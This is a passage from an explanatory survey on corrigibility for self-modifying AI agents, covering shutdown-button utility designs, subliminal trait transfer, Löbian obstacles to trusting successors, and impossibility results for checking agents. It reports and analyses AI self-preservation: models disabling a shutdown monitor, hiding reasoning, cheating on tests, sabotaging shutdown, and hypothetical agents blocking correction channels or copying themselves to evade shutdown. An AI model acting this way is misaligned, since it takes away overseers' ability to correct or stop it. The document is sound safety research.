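Tallam uses the result to argue that delay makes rollback less effective, because an edit has more time to shape memories and perhaps later training. This is plausible, but the experiment restored the description at only one point, so it did not measure the effect of waiting. If the argument is right, an owner who reviews the assistant's text once a month may be too late to undo an edit that starts shaping its notes on the first night.

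### Traits that pass through training data

A trait can also outlast the model that had it, through data that seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. When they trained a "student" from the same base model on a filtered set of these sequences, the student acquired the trait.

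The student acquired the trait. In one experiment, a model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training on the numbers and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The effect also occurred when the training data was computer code or written reasoning, and when the trait was a tendency to give harmful answers.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Let the teacher and student start with the same parameters, and suppose that the teacher acquired its trait through a small change $\delta$ to them. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how small changes to the parameters affect the model's outputs on the training inputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move in the direction $J^{\mathsf T}J\delta$. To see whether this agrees with the teacher's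 change, we multiply the two:

$$\delta^{\mathsf T}(J^{\mathsf T}J\delta) = \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The result is never negative, so the student's step never goes against the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are about. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind, but it covers only a single small step. It doesn't guarantee that a trait will pass through ordinary training, which takes many steps and usually uses samples of the teacher's output.

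The shared starting point is important, since Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found that rewording the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. They traced most of the transfer to a few places in the data where teachers with different traits would have produced different next words or symbols.

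A rollback can recreate the conditions for this effect. Suppose an owner updates the assistant's network, finds a harmful tendency in the new version, and restores the old network. If the owner then trains it on data that the discarded version produced, the student and teacher share a starting point, as in the experiments. The tendency might return even though nobody can find it in the data. Neither set of experiments tested a rollback, so we don't know how often this would happen. The owner could avoid the risk by discarding everything the faulty version generated, but would need a record of which version produced each piece of data.

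## What must a corrigible agent's self-model contain?

An owner can roll back the office assistant only if the assistant doesn't interfere with the backups or the owner's access to them. It may have a motive to interfere, because an agent that maximizes expected utility usually gets more of what it currently values if nobody changes its goals or switches it off. Researchers have proposed several ways to remove this default motive. All of them rely on some description of how people can correct the agent, and an omission from that description can bring the motive back.

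### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares and colleagues ask that a corrigible agent accept correction and preserve the means for it. The agent must also not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and preferably it should help them correct it. If a safety measure breaks, the agent should repair it or at least tell someone.

To study the problem exactly, they reduce it to a single shutdown button and ask what utility function the agent should have. The function should:

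- give the agent a reason to shut down when someone presses the button;
- give it no reason to prevent a press;
- give it no reason to press the button itself or to make someone else press it;
- give it a reason to build subagents and successors only if those also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise make the agent pursue its normal task.

They knew of no function that does all five.

An agent needs almost no self-knowledge to shut down on command, because a switch that cuts the power works on any machine. The requirement about subagents and successors takes far more, because the agent has to recognize which of its actions create or change an agent and predict whether the result will still obey. The office assistant has to do this every night when its update routine rewrites the instruction text, and whenever it starts a helper or writes a script that will keep running after the assistant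 has stopped.

### Compensation for being shut down

In Soares and colleagues' model, the agent takes an action, sees whether anyone has pressed the shutdown button, and then takes another action. The utility function $U_N$ scores the normal task, and $U_S$ scores how well the agent shuts down. The simplest design uses $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if somebody does.

Suppose the task is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 2. The agent then loses 8 from a press, and it would give up as much as 8 to avoid a press that it considered certain. If shutdown is worth 15 instead, the agent gains 5 from a press, and if it can't reach the button, it might deliberately do something harmful so that people press it. Thornley has proved three theorems about how easily agents that meet innocent-looking conditions acquire a motive to prevent or cause a press.

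Stuart Armstrong's remedy was to compensate the agent for the difference. The online entry *utility indifference* calls his technical report the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem, and adds that it didn't succeed. Soares and colleagues study this variation on it:

$$U(a_1, o, a_2) = \begin{cases} U_N(a_1, o, a_2) & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S(a_1, o, a_2) + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

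$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1]$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two actions, $o$ is what the agent observes between them, and $f$ is the compensation. In the example, $f = 10 - 2 = 8$. Shutdown is now worth $2 + 8 = 10$, the same as the task, so the agent won't give up any utility to affect the button. The agent still shuts down when somebody presses the button, because it receives the 8 whatever it does next. If ignoring the press would score 0, the agent compares $0 + 8$ for ignoring it with $2 + 8$ for shutting down.

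A fixed compensation of 8 would soon stop working. If a setback reduced the value of the task to 4, shutdown would still be worth 10 and the agent would want someone to press the button. The formula instead lowers the compensation to 2. To apply the formula, the agent needs up-to-date estimates of how well it would do if it continued and if it stopped. Both are predictions about itself that come from its operative self-model, so the compensation is only as accurate as that model.

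### Side effects of the compensation

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, another entry on the method, also requires the agent to want to keep the switch working, even if it can modify itself. Soares and colleagues prove that their formula does not produce such an agent. Their example is an agent that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the software obey the shutdown button loses 0.1 of the task's value, and that machinery that ignores the button would be disastrous in a shutdown.

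| Control software | Task | Shutdown | Compensation | Total, no press | Total, press |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9.9 | 2 | 7.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 | 10 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores the button because the compensation also makes up for the disaster. It makes the same choice no matter how large the harm or how small the saving.

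Without compensation, the agent would have chosen the safe software. If it expected a 10% chance of a press, the safe version would be worth $0.9 \times 9.9 + 0.1 \times 2 = 9.11$, and the unsafe one $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 1{,}000 = -91$. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reproduces explanations by MIRI, describes the same pattern for successors. An agent whose goal switches when someone presses the button will build successors whose goals switch too, but it also wants to control the button. Compensation removes its interest in controlling the button, but also its interest in whether shutdown works. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, according to Soares and colleagues, but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and so accept bad gambles.

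Another odd result of the formula is that the agent maximizes the value of its task on the condition that nobody presses the button, because the two cases always have equal value. Suppose a coin toss will be worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then, if the button has not been pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10, even though the coin still lands tails half the time.

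Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix this. *A shutdown problem proposal* applies this idea by having the agent consider what would happen if someone set the button to "not pressed" from outside. Setting the button has no effect on the coin, so the arm is worth only 5 and the agent has no reason to build it. But such an agent acts as though the button will never be pressed. The office assistant might then start moving the only copy of an archive, a job that is dangerous to leave half finished, without allowing for the chance of being stopped partway.

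### Two kinds of omission

The office assistant's owner can correct it in five ways, rather than with a single button: editing the instruction text, deleting notes, replacing the policy, changing the update routine or switching off the machine. Someone has to list these routes before any formula can cover them, and the agent has its own model of which routes exist.

Suppose the owner writes corrections in a file that the update routine reads each night, and the assistant's operative self-model doesn't include this file. The assistant has no motive to block the corrections, because it doesn't expect the file to affect it. But it may delete the file to free disk space, or rewrite the routine in a way that skips it. Compensating the assistant for corrections can't prevent this, because it doesn't foresee any.

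Some designs depend on the agent not modeling itself. Hudson notes in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) that Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's method for safely interrupting agents works only if the agent's description of the world leaves out both the agent and the shutdown signals. A capable agent may soon discover what was left out. In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, MIRI imagines an AI that reads about the button in its own documentation, or finds the lines of code that would switch its goal and deletes them.

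Telling the assistant what the file is for would not be enough to protect it. An indifferent agent won't give up any task value to block a correction or to keep one possible. If deleting the file saved space worth 0.01 to the task, the assistant would delete it even knowing what it was for. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* therefore makes preserving access to the switch a separate objective with priority over the task.

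Now suppose the assistant knows about the file, but the designers defined the compensation using a declared self-model that lists only the shutdown button. The task is worth 10 if the assistant blocks the correction and 4 if it allows the correction, and the act of blocking subtracts 1.

$$\text{block: } 10 - 1 = 9 \qquad \text{allow: } 4 \qquad \text{gain from resisting: } 5$$

If the declared model had included the file, the compensation would have been 6. Allowing the correction would then have been worth 10, and blocking it would still have been worth 9.

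The owner might use the file only occasionally. If the assistant expects a correction with probability $p$, leaving the file alone is worth $10 - 6p$, so the assistant blocks the file whenever $p$ is above $1/6$. It may therefore behave well while it thinks corrections are rare, and start to resist when the owner becomes dissatisfied and corrections become likely. Tests of the shutdown button wouldn't reveal the problem, because the assistant is indifferent to the button.

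The agent may even prefer being shut down to being corrected through the file. Shutdown by the button leaves it with 10 and a correction through the file leaves it with 4, so it would give up as much as 6 to have the owner press the button instead. Compensating an agent for only some kinds of correction gives it a motive to steer people toward the ones it is compensated for.

The designers could try to penalize resistance, but they would also have to define what counts as resistance. Soares and colleagues argue that an agent penalized for deception would still gain from misleading its programmers, and would search for ways of misleading them that the definition doesn't cover. They consider it dangerous to run any code that does such a search, even if everyone expects the search to fail.

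### Rules about "the agent"

The declared self-model must also specify what counts as the agent. Suppose that $U_S$ gives the maximum score when the original computer switches off. The agent could start a copy of itself on another computer, let the owner shut down the original, and get that score while the copy keeps working. Soares and colleagues conclude that the score for a shutdown must depend on what the agent built earlier, including any successor that people cannot shut down, as well as on its last action.

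The subagent may be a simple script that keeps deleting duplicate files every hour. It need not be hostile. The rule "the assistant must stop when the operator asks" doesn't mention the script, and the script contains no such rule.

A broader rule, requiring everything the agent has started to stop at once, could itself do harm. If the agent is putting up a building, halting all its machinery immediately could endanger people nearby. Taking down what it has already built would require parts of the agent to stay active for hours or days. Soares and colleagues also ask how much effort the agent should put into making sure that its helpers will obey. An agent told to ensure this no matter what it takes might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that people could still shut it down.

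### Holtman's button and the problem of finding it

Koen Holtman's 2019 paper presents a safety layer for utility-maximizing agents that can reason about preserving their own utility function. Like Armstrong's method, it adds a term to the utility function that cancels what the agent expects to gain or lose from a correction. Holtman later explained such terms as interventions on the present state of the world rather than conditional probabilities. He proves that the resulting agent meets six requirements, five of them from Soares and colleagues, under certain conditions. One is that the agent's world is not too hostile, since no design can guarantee that outside forces won't damage the agent.

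Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of Soares's co-authors, said in an online discussion that he would be very surprised if the paper lived up to its abstract, though he had not yet read it. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, suspected that the result held only for a known environment and an agent with a known ontology, the set of things and events it uses to represent the world. In that case, the designers could identify the event "someone pressed the button" in the agent's world model. But Turner asked how an agent that only receives a 0 or a 1 from the button would tell whether a person had pressed it or a rock had fallen on it.

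Holtman replied that his agent doesn't have to tell whether a person or a rock pressed the stop button, because any press stops it. He preferred the occasional accidental shutdown to relying on a learned classifier to make that distinction in an emergency. He also pointed out that engineers routinely identify simple signals such as stop buttons in the world models of existing AI systems. He advised waiting for a major breakthrough before building an agent that rebuilds its entire reasoning system and might end up with different concepts.

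This answer works well for a button with its own wire, but it helps less with the office assistant, whose owner often corrects it by editing text or deleting notes. Those changes look much like the ones the assistant makes itself, so somebody has to specify which edits count as corrections. The requirement about successors also needs a definition of "successor", which is even harder to reduce to a single bit. An agent that can rewrite any of its parts comes close to the kind that Holtman advises against building.

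### Letting the agent refuse

Hudson takes a different approach, which doesn't require designers to list every way of blocking a correction. Hudson published the first version in October 2025. The method works as follows:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse any correction that arrives through a designated channel. Each action $a$ now comes in two forms, $a_0$ (refuse corrections while doing it) and $a_1$ (accept them).
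2. Predict how much value each action would have under the original goal if the agent refused corrections. Call this $Q(s, a_0)$, where $s$ is the present state.
3. Reward the agent with this value whether or not it actually refuses, and add a small bonus $\delta$ if it accepts.
4. Make the agent care only about the reward for its present choice.

The new reward is

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot [i = 1],$$

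where the bracket equals 1 if the agent accepts corrections and 0 if it refuses. With the assistant's values from before, a bonus of 0.1 and a correction that is certain to come, the choices look like this:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the work, refuse corrections | 10 | 10 |
| Do the work, accept corrections | 4 | 10.1 |
| Block the channel first, refuse corrections | 9 | 9 |
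| Block the channel first, accept corrections | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the original goal, refusing without penalty is already better than any blocking that takes effort or resources, including methods nobody thought of. The transformed goal then makes accepting slightly better than refusing. The agent has no incentive to preserve its future influence, because the predictions in its present reward already include everything it values.

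Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself. Until the first correction request, the agent also serves the original goal as well as an agent with that goal would. This comparison assumes that an agent's goal affects the world only through the agent's actions.

The designers still have to list the channels. Suppose the owner corrects the assistant by deleting notes, which is not a designated channel. Refusing has no effect on the deletion, so doing the work has a predicted value of only 4, while blocking the deletion first raises it to 9. The transformed goal adds the same 0.1 to both, so resisting again gains 5. Hudson intends this for unauthorized channels, because an agent that accepted every change would be easy for outsiders to misuse. But the agent also resists correction through a legitimate channel that someone forgot to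 list.

The proof also doesn't rule out an agent blocking the channels when doing so has no downside for it. Hudson therefore advises designers to make such disruption at least slightly disadvantageous to the agent. An agent may also prevent its own shutdown unintentionally, as when the assistant deletes the corrections file to free up space.

### Self-modification and new agents under Hudson's method

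An agent might try to earn more reward by changing its goal, or by changing the part that predicts values. Hudson removes this motive by giving the agent its reward after it has chosen an action but before it carries the action out, so any change it makes to itself comes too late to affect that reward. The result holds even if the agent has learned a goal somewhat different from the intended one, as long as that goal has the same timing and looks no further ahead. The result covers only deliberate changes, so the assistant's nightly routine could still accidentally delete the line about stopping.

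Hudson lets the agent refuse corrections to itself and to every subagent or successor it creates, so it has no reason to prefer helpers that resist correction. Because such helpers might still take fewer resources to build, the agent also receives a penalty for creating them that is larger than any possible difference in value between two actions. The proof assumes that the set of actions that create such agents is already specified. Hudson leaves a full definition to later work and suggests a rough substitute for now, which is the set of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This would not cover the assistant's hourly script.

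### Tests and criticisms

Hudson tested the method in two small simulated worlds. In one, an agent had to cross a tile that could send a shutdown signal, but it could first push a button to disable the tile. There were two such tiles, only one of which was a designated channel. In the first published results, the transformed agent accepted shutdown in about 90% of training runs, which was roughly how often the signal came. No other version accepted shutdown in as many as 10% of runs.

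In the other world, an agent earned rewards for picking ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision triggered an update that made it pick only ripe fruit. The transformed agent came closest to accepting updates while otherwise picking fruit as if updates didn't exist. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well, but it often led the agent to ignore ripe fruit next to it and look for supervised fruit to get updated.

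In a third experiment, Hudson gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat.

| Instructions | Cheated | Disabled the monitor | Tried to hide their reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 91.7% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| Pass the tests; the monitor can be disabled | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
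| Pursue the transformed goal | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The models almost stopped resisting the monitor, but they cheated as often as before. An agent can accept correction and still do the wrong thing until someone corrects it. The models received the goal in their instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on the transformed reward would have the same effect. Hudson proposes testing this.

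A reader of an early online version of the paper questioned how anyone could train such an agent. To learn what happens when it refuses corrections, the agent must sometimes refuse them, and it may need a lot of practice. The reader thought this was possible only in a simulation. Hudson answered that a pretrained model would need much less practice, and that training powerful agents outside simulations is difficult with any method. The reader also doubted that trained systems optimize their reward at all. Hudson agreed that they might not, but argued that such systems would also have less reason to resist, and that the transformed reward would still reinforce accepting corrections.

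The reader also questioned Hudson's assumption about decision theory, which is that the agent judges an action only by its effects. The reader replied that a language model could choose to reason differently. Hudson named this assumption and the lack of a definition of creating an agent as the method's main theoretical weaknesses.

### Unwilling or unable to learn

All these designs try to give the agent the right motives. People disagree about how strongly today's language models resist correction. MIRI cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted a change to its preferences, and believes its theory predicted this. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* replies that later work found similarly capable models that did not resist. The commenter also mentions Palisade Research's tests in which models sabotaged their own shutdown, and cites Neel Nanda's finding that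 the models were mostly confused about their instructions. A Palisade researcher answered that some models still sabotaged their shutdown after being told explicitly which command took priority.

An agent may be impossible to correct even if it has no wish to resist. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) distinguishes motivational incorrigibility, in which the agent doesn't want correction, from structural incorrigibility, in which it can no longer learn from correction. In the structural case, the owner can still send corrections and the agent still processes them, but they no longer change its general behavior.

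Suppose each correction removes a fraction $w$ of the gap between what the assistant does and what the owner wants. With $w = 0.5$, five corrections leave $0.5^5$, or about 3%, of the gap. If the assistant has changed its update routine so that $w = 0.01$, five corrections leave $0.99^5$, or about 95%. It might have made this change simply because giving less weight to interruptions improved its performance on its usual tasks.

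The assistant could also lose a concept it needs to understand the correction. If it no longer distinguishes drafts from legal records, it can only follow an instruction to keep legal records as a list of exceptions, which won't cover new files. Or it might adopt a rule for accepting changes that rejects anything that would make it more responsive to the owner. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent that optimizes its performance may drift toward such states, because corrections often reduce the performance it measures.

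Wang and colleagues' own experiment gives this little support. They trained a small classifier up to a fixed limit and compared it with one trained for 2.4 times as long. Accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. They then gave both the same small set of corrections. Accuracy on related examples rose by 0.50 percentage points in the first classifier and 0.44 in the second, a difference far smaller than the reported error ranges of 0.39 and 0.33. Neither classifier modified its own learning procedure. Wang and colleagues present the study as a toy illustration and point to better evidence from other research, which found that deep networks can lose some of their ability to learn during long training.

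A self-modifying agent that is willing to accept correction must also predict how each modification will affect its ability to learn. Its self-model must therefore cover its update routine and its rule for accepting modifications, as well as the goal and the button. Wang and colleagues propose testing the modified agent by giving it a fixed set of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes. The agent could keep a modification only if performance didn't fall and its response to the corrections stayed above a set minimum. They add that the agent must not be able to rewrite this check, or it could remove it.

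## What can be proved about an agent that rewrites itself?

An agent could test each modification before accepting it, but tests cover only the situations someone thought to try. A proof could cover every situation. Researchers have found such proofs for some agents and have shown that others are impossible. Both kinds of result depend heavily on what the agent can change.

### Löb's theorem

A formal proof system, such as Peano arithmetic (the standard theory of whole numbers), consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Proofs are strings of symbols, and strings can be encoded as numbers, so a system like Peano arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. Let $F$ be such a system, and let $\Box P$ stand for "$F$ has a proof of $P$".

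We might expect $F$ to be able to prove $\Box P \to P$ for every statement $P$, since this only expresses confidence that whatever $F$ proves is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this confidence has a price:

$$\text{if } F \text{ proves } (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } F \text{ proves } P.$$

So $F$ can prove $\Box P \to P$ (if $F$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true) only if it can prove $P$. If $P$ is a contradiction, $\Box P \to P$ means that $F$ is consistent, so $F$ can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that this special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

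The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as a quine does. Let $L$ be a sentence that $F$ can prove equivalent to "if $F$ proves $L$, then $P$".

1. If $F$ proves $L$, it also proves "if $F$ proves $L$, then $P$". It can verify that it has proved $L$, so it proves $P$. $F$ can carry out this reasoning itself, which gives $\Box L \to \Box P$.
2. We assumed that $F$ proves $\Box P \to P$. It can therefore prove $\Box L \to P$.
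3. But $\Box L \to P$ is equivalent to $L$, so $F$ has proved $L$.
4. $F$ can verify that proof too, which gives $\Box L$, and $P$ follows.

*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) describes a danger for any decision policy that can conclude "if I accept this claim, it will be correct". Such a policy ends up accepting the claim, so someone could exploit it by writing a risky claim that comes true only because the policy accepts it.

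The same theorem can help two agents cooperate. In a game between programs that can read each other's code, suppose a program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of FairBot will then cooperate with each other. To see why, let $P$ be "both copies cooperate". If $F$ proves $P$, both copies can find the proof, and both cooperate. $F$ can prove this from their code, so it proves $\Box P \to P$, and by Löb's theorem it proves $P$. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. The two copies still cooperate if that length is large enough, so the theorem also matters for agents with limited computing time.

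### Approving an equally strong successor

LessWrong's short reference entry *Tiling Agents* calls an agent "tiling" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling in 2013 with agents that act only after proving that the action serves their goal.

Suppose the office assistant works this way. It takes an action $a$ only if $F$ proves that $a$ is safe. It now wants to install a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. To approve the successor, the assistant has to prove that everything the successor does will be safe. It knows that the successor will take an action only if $F$ proves the action safe. To get from there to the conclusion it wants, it needs

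$$\Box(a \text{ is safe}) \to (a \text{ is safe})$$

for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, if $F$ proves this for an action, it also proves that the action is safe. If $F$ proved it for all actions, it would "prove" that deleting the only copy of an archive is safe, and its proofs would be worthless. If it doesn't, the assistant can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. This is the Löbian obstacle.

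The obstacle doesn't mean the successor is dangerous. The assistant could check each of the successor's proofs as it arrives, because checking a proof doesn't require trusting whoever found it. But the assistant would then have to stay and supervise. It could also check every action in advance if it could predict them all, but a better successor is usually built to think of things its predecessor can't.

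The designers could build the assistant to act on its successor's proofs without first proving them reliable. The approval would then rest on the designers' judgement of $F$. Mathematicians do something similar when they trust a formal system, since, according to the lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, belief in a system's consistency has to come from outside it.

Too much trust causes a different failure, which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's goal is for a button to be pressed at some point. Today's version reasons that tomorrow's version will act only on a proof that the button will be pressed. Because today's version trusts that proof, it concludes that the button will be pressed and leaves it alone. Every later version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button.

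### Escapes and their costs

The simplest way around the obstacle is to build successors that use weaker proof systems. Given a system $F_0$, let $F_1$ be $F_0$ plus the assumption that whatever $F_0$ proves is true. Let $F_2$ add the same assumption about $F_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $F_5$ can approve a successor that uses $F_4$. But after five rewrites the agent has reached $F_0$ and cannot approve another successor of this kind. Each version can also prove less than its parent, although the rewrite was meant to improve the agent.

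Fallenstein suggested replacing the fixed number with a symbol for an unspecified finite number. Parent and child can then follow the same written rules, but the symbol stands for a number one lower in the child. The trust still ends after finitely many steps, but nobody has to choose the number of steps beforehand.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe an infinite sequence of systems in which each trusts the next. The trust depends on a condition that holds at every stage, but the systems can prove that it fails at some stage. An agent using one of these systems would therefore hold a false belief about its line of successors.

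All these constructions concern agents that demand certainty. Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that an agent that reasons this way would trust its successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport try to provide such a result in *Understanding Trust* (2025).

### Trust as not wanting to interfere

Demski and colleagues define trust as follows: one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties trusts its own later versions to keep them. The definition of trust also covers corrigibility, because an AI system that trusts people in this sense would not prefer to interfere with their decisions about it.

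Many agents fail this test because of how they make decisions. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for \$10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent \$100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 - \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 = 45$ dollars. Once the agent has seen heads, paying only loses it \$10, so an ordinary agent would refuse. Before the toss, such an agent therefore has a reason to turn itself into one that pays.

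Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this reason. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it saw the coin, so it pays without modifying itself.

Demski and colleagues first consider an updateless agent that chooses its whole policy at once. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that the agent's success depends only on its outward behaviour, not on how it produces that behaviour. Any self-modifying policy then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this result hardly involves trust, because the agent makes only one decision and never has to rely on a later version of itself.

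An agent that chooses one action at a time can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes that its other choice is red with probability $p$, then red is worth $5p$ and green is worth $10(1-p)$. It presses red whenever $p$ is above $2/3$, so it could end up with \$5 instead of \$10 and would have a reason to modify itself.

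To rule this out, Demski and colleagues assume that the agent never gets stuck in this way. The proof then works, but they call the assumption bold and unjustifiable, because the agent's trust in itself comes directly from it. They then replace it with narrower assumptions. The main one is that the agent expects leaving a choice to its own later optimization to turn out at least as well as any choice it could fix now. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines what happens if this holds only approximately. With an error of $\varepsilon$, the agent might prefer some modification by up to $\varepsilon$. For the agent to learn to trust itself, the error has to shrink to zero for all the relevant choices at once.

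Demski and colleagues present their theorems as sketches. In their model, each self-modifying action comes with an accurate list of the choices it will alter. The office assistant's nightly rewrite has no such list. If the rewrite also changes how strongly the notes influence the policy, the theorem doesn't apply.

### Rice's theorem and Nayebi's impossibility result

Rice's theorem, from 1953, presents a different obstacle: it rules out most procedures meant to check any agent at all. It concerns what a program computes rather than its text. If some programs have a property of this kind and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it would ever delete anything, although it's easy to check whether a program contains the word "delete".

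Nayebi proves a result of this kind for corrigibility. He imagines that an attacker has overwritten an agent's values, and asks whether the altered agent has any chance of ever violating corrigibility in a given environment. No procedure can answer this correctly for every agent and environment. His proof reduces the question to the halting problem, and a simple construction shows why such a reduction works:

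1. Take any program $p$.
2. Write an agent that does its work obediently and runs one more step of $p$ between tasks.
3. Have the agent disable its off switch if $p$ ever stops.

This agent violates corrigibility if and only if $p$ halts. A procedure that could decide whether any given agent violates corrigibility would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. According to Nayebi, a more powerful oversight procedure would also fail to decide every case if the agents can consult it too.

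*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) analyses an agent together with a proposed modification to it, rather than a single program. It uses Kleene's recursion theorem to build programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions. Such a program can defeat any checker that always gives an answer by running the checker on itself and behaving badly only if the checker approves, much as the contrary assistant defeats a predictor.

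None of this prevents proofs about particular agents, and designers can choose to build one they understand. If the assistant can only switch between ten configurations, and none of them includes a command that deletes files, someone can prove that it will never delete a file through those configurations. A checker can also answer "I don't know". Rice's theorem guarantees that some safe modifications will lack a proof, so an owner who accepts only modifications with a valid proof of safety will reject some safe ones. The owner will never accept an unsafe one, provided that the proof's assumptions are true.

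### Nayebi's guarantees for a particular design

Nayebi also proposes an agent and proves that it is corrigible under certain conditions. In his basic model, the agent can act at once and bypass the off switch, turn itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop it. Its utility is a weighted sum of five objectives, with weights far enough apart that safety always outweighs the task. The following weights satisfy his conditions if the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the smallest penalty for a side effect is 0.5:

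| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Wait for approval | 10 |
| Keep the off switch working | 7 |
| Tell the truth | 6 |
| Avoid side effects that reduce future options | 5 |
| Do the task | 1 |

Waiting scores $+1$ on the first objective and acting without approval scores $-1$, so waiting gains 20. By waiting, the agent could lose at most 12 on truthfulness, 5 on side effects and 2 on the task, a total of 19, so it always waits. Nayebi proves that in a single round, an agent that maximizes this sum perfectly also leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and then does the task as well as these limits allow. The theorem assumes that the agent can measure all five objectives correctly, including whether each of its messages is true. The objectives reward waiting directly, so the theorem's contribution is to show that the other objectives can't outweigh that reward.

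If the objectives or the agent's planning are slightly wrong, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the errors. With the weights above, the probability of failure is at most 3.2 times the planning error plus 12.8 times the utility error. If both errors are 0.01, the bound is 16%.

A theorem about many rounds matters more for a self-modifying agent, but its conditions are severe. A gain in later rounds must never be large enough to outweigh a safety objective now. Nayebi requires each safety margin to exceed

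$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5),$$

where the $\alpha$s are the five weights, $B$ is the largest possible task value and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. One of these margins is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, while the sum in brackets is always more than $4\alpha_4$. The requirement can therefore hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is less than 1, which means that $\gamma$ must be below $1/9$. With the weights in the table, it would have to be below 0.009. The theorem covers only agents that care very little about the next round and almost nothing about the one after.

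The bound on failures also grows with the number of rounds, because it contains the factor $1 + \gamma^{-1} + \gamma^{-2} + \dots$, with one term per round. With $\gamma = 0.1$, this factor reaches 11,111 after five rounds. Tětek and colleagues' bound for imperfect self-modifying agents grows for the same reason. A loss that is small as judged at the start can be large as judged later.

Nayebi's theorem also assumes that every subagent the agent creates inherits the five objectives exactly. This assumption meets the requirement about successors by definition, but only for the things that the model includes as subagents. The hourly script that deletes duplicate files would need to be included as one.

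Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average, and that an agent can do good on average without being corrigible. For his agent to be beneficial even in one round, the person with the off switch must stop it whenever the evidence suggests that stopping is better, and switching it off must not itself be harmful on average.

### Certifying a limited number of steps

No procedure can check every agent for all time, so Nayebi considers only a limited number of steps. He states that a randomized procedure can efficiently decide whether an agent has zero probability of violating corrigibility within those steps, and that the check can keep the agent's internal details private.

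Running an agent many times can't establish that its risk is exactly zero. If it misbehaves once in a billion runs, a million test runs will show no misbehavior 99.9% of the time. An efficient test for zero risk could also determine whether a long logical formula can be made true, a problem that most computer scientists believe has no efficient solution. To use the test this way, we could build an agent that sets the formula's variables to true or false at random and disables its off switch only if the formula comes out true. The agent's risk would be zero exactly if no choice of values made the formula true.

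Testing can support a weaker claim. If 3,000 independent runs show no violation, we can be about 95% confident that the risk per run is below one in a thousand. This bound holds only for the number of steps tested, and only if the test environment resembles the real one. The office assistant might pass a week-long test and then change its own policy the following night.

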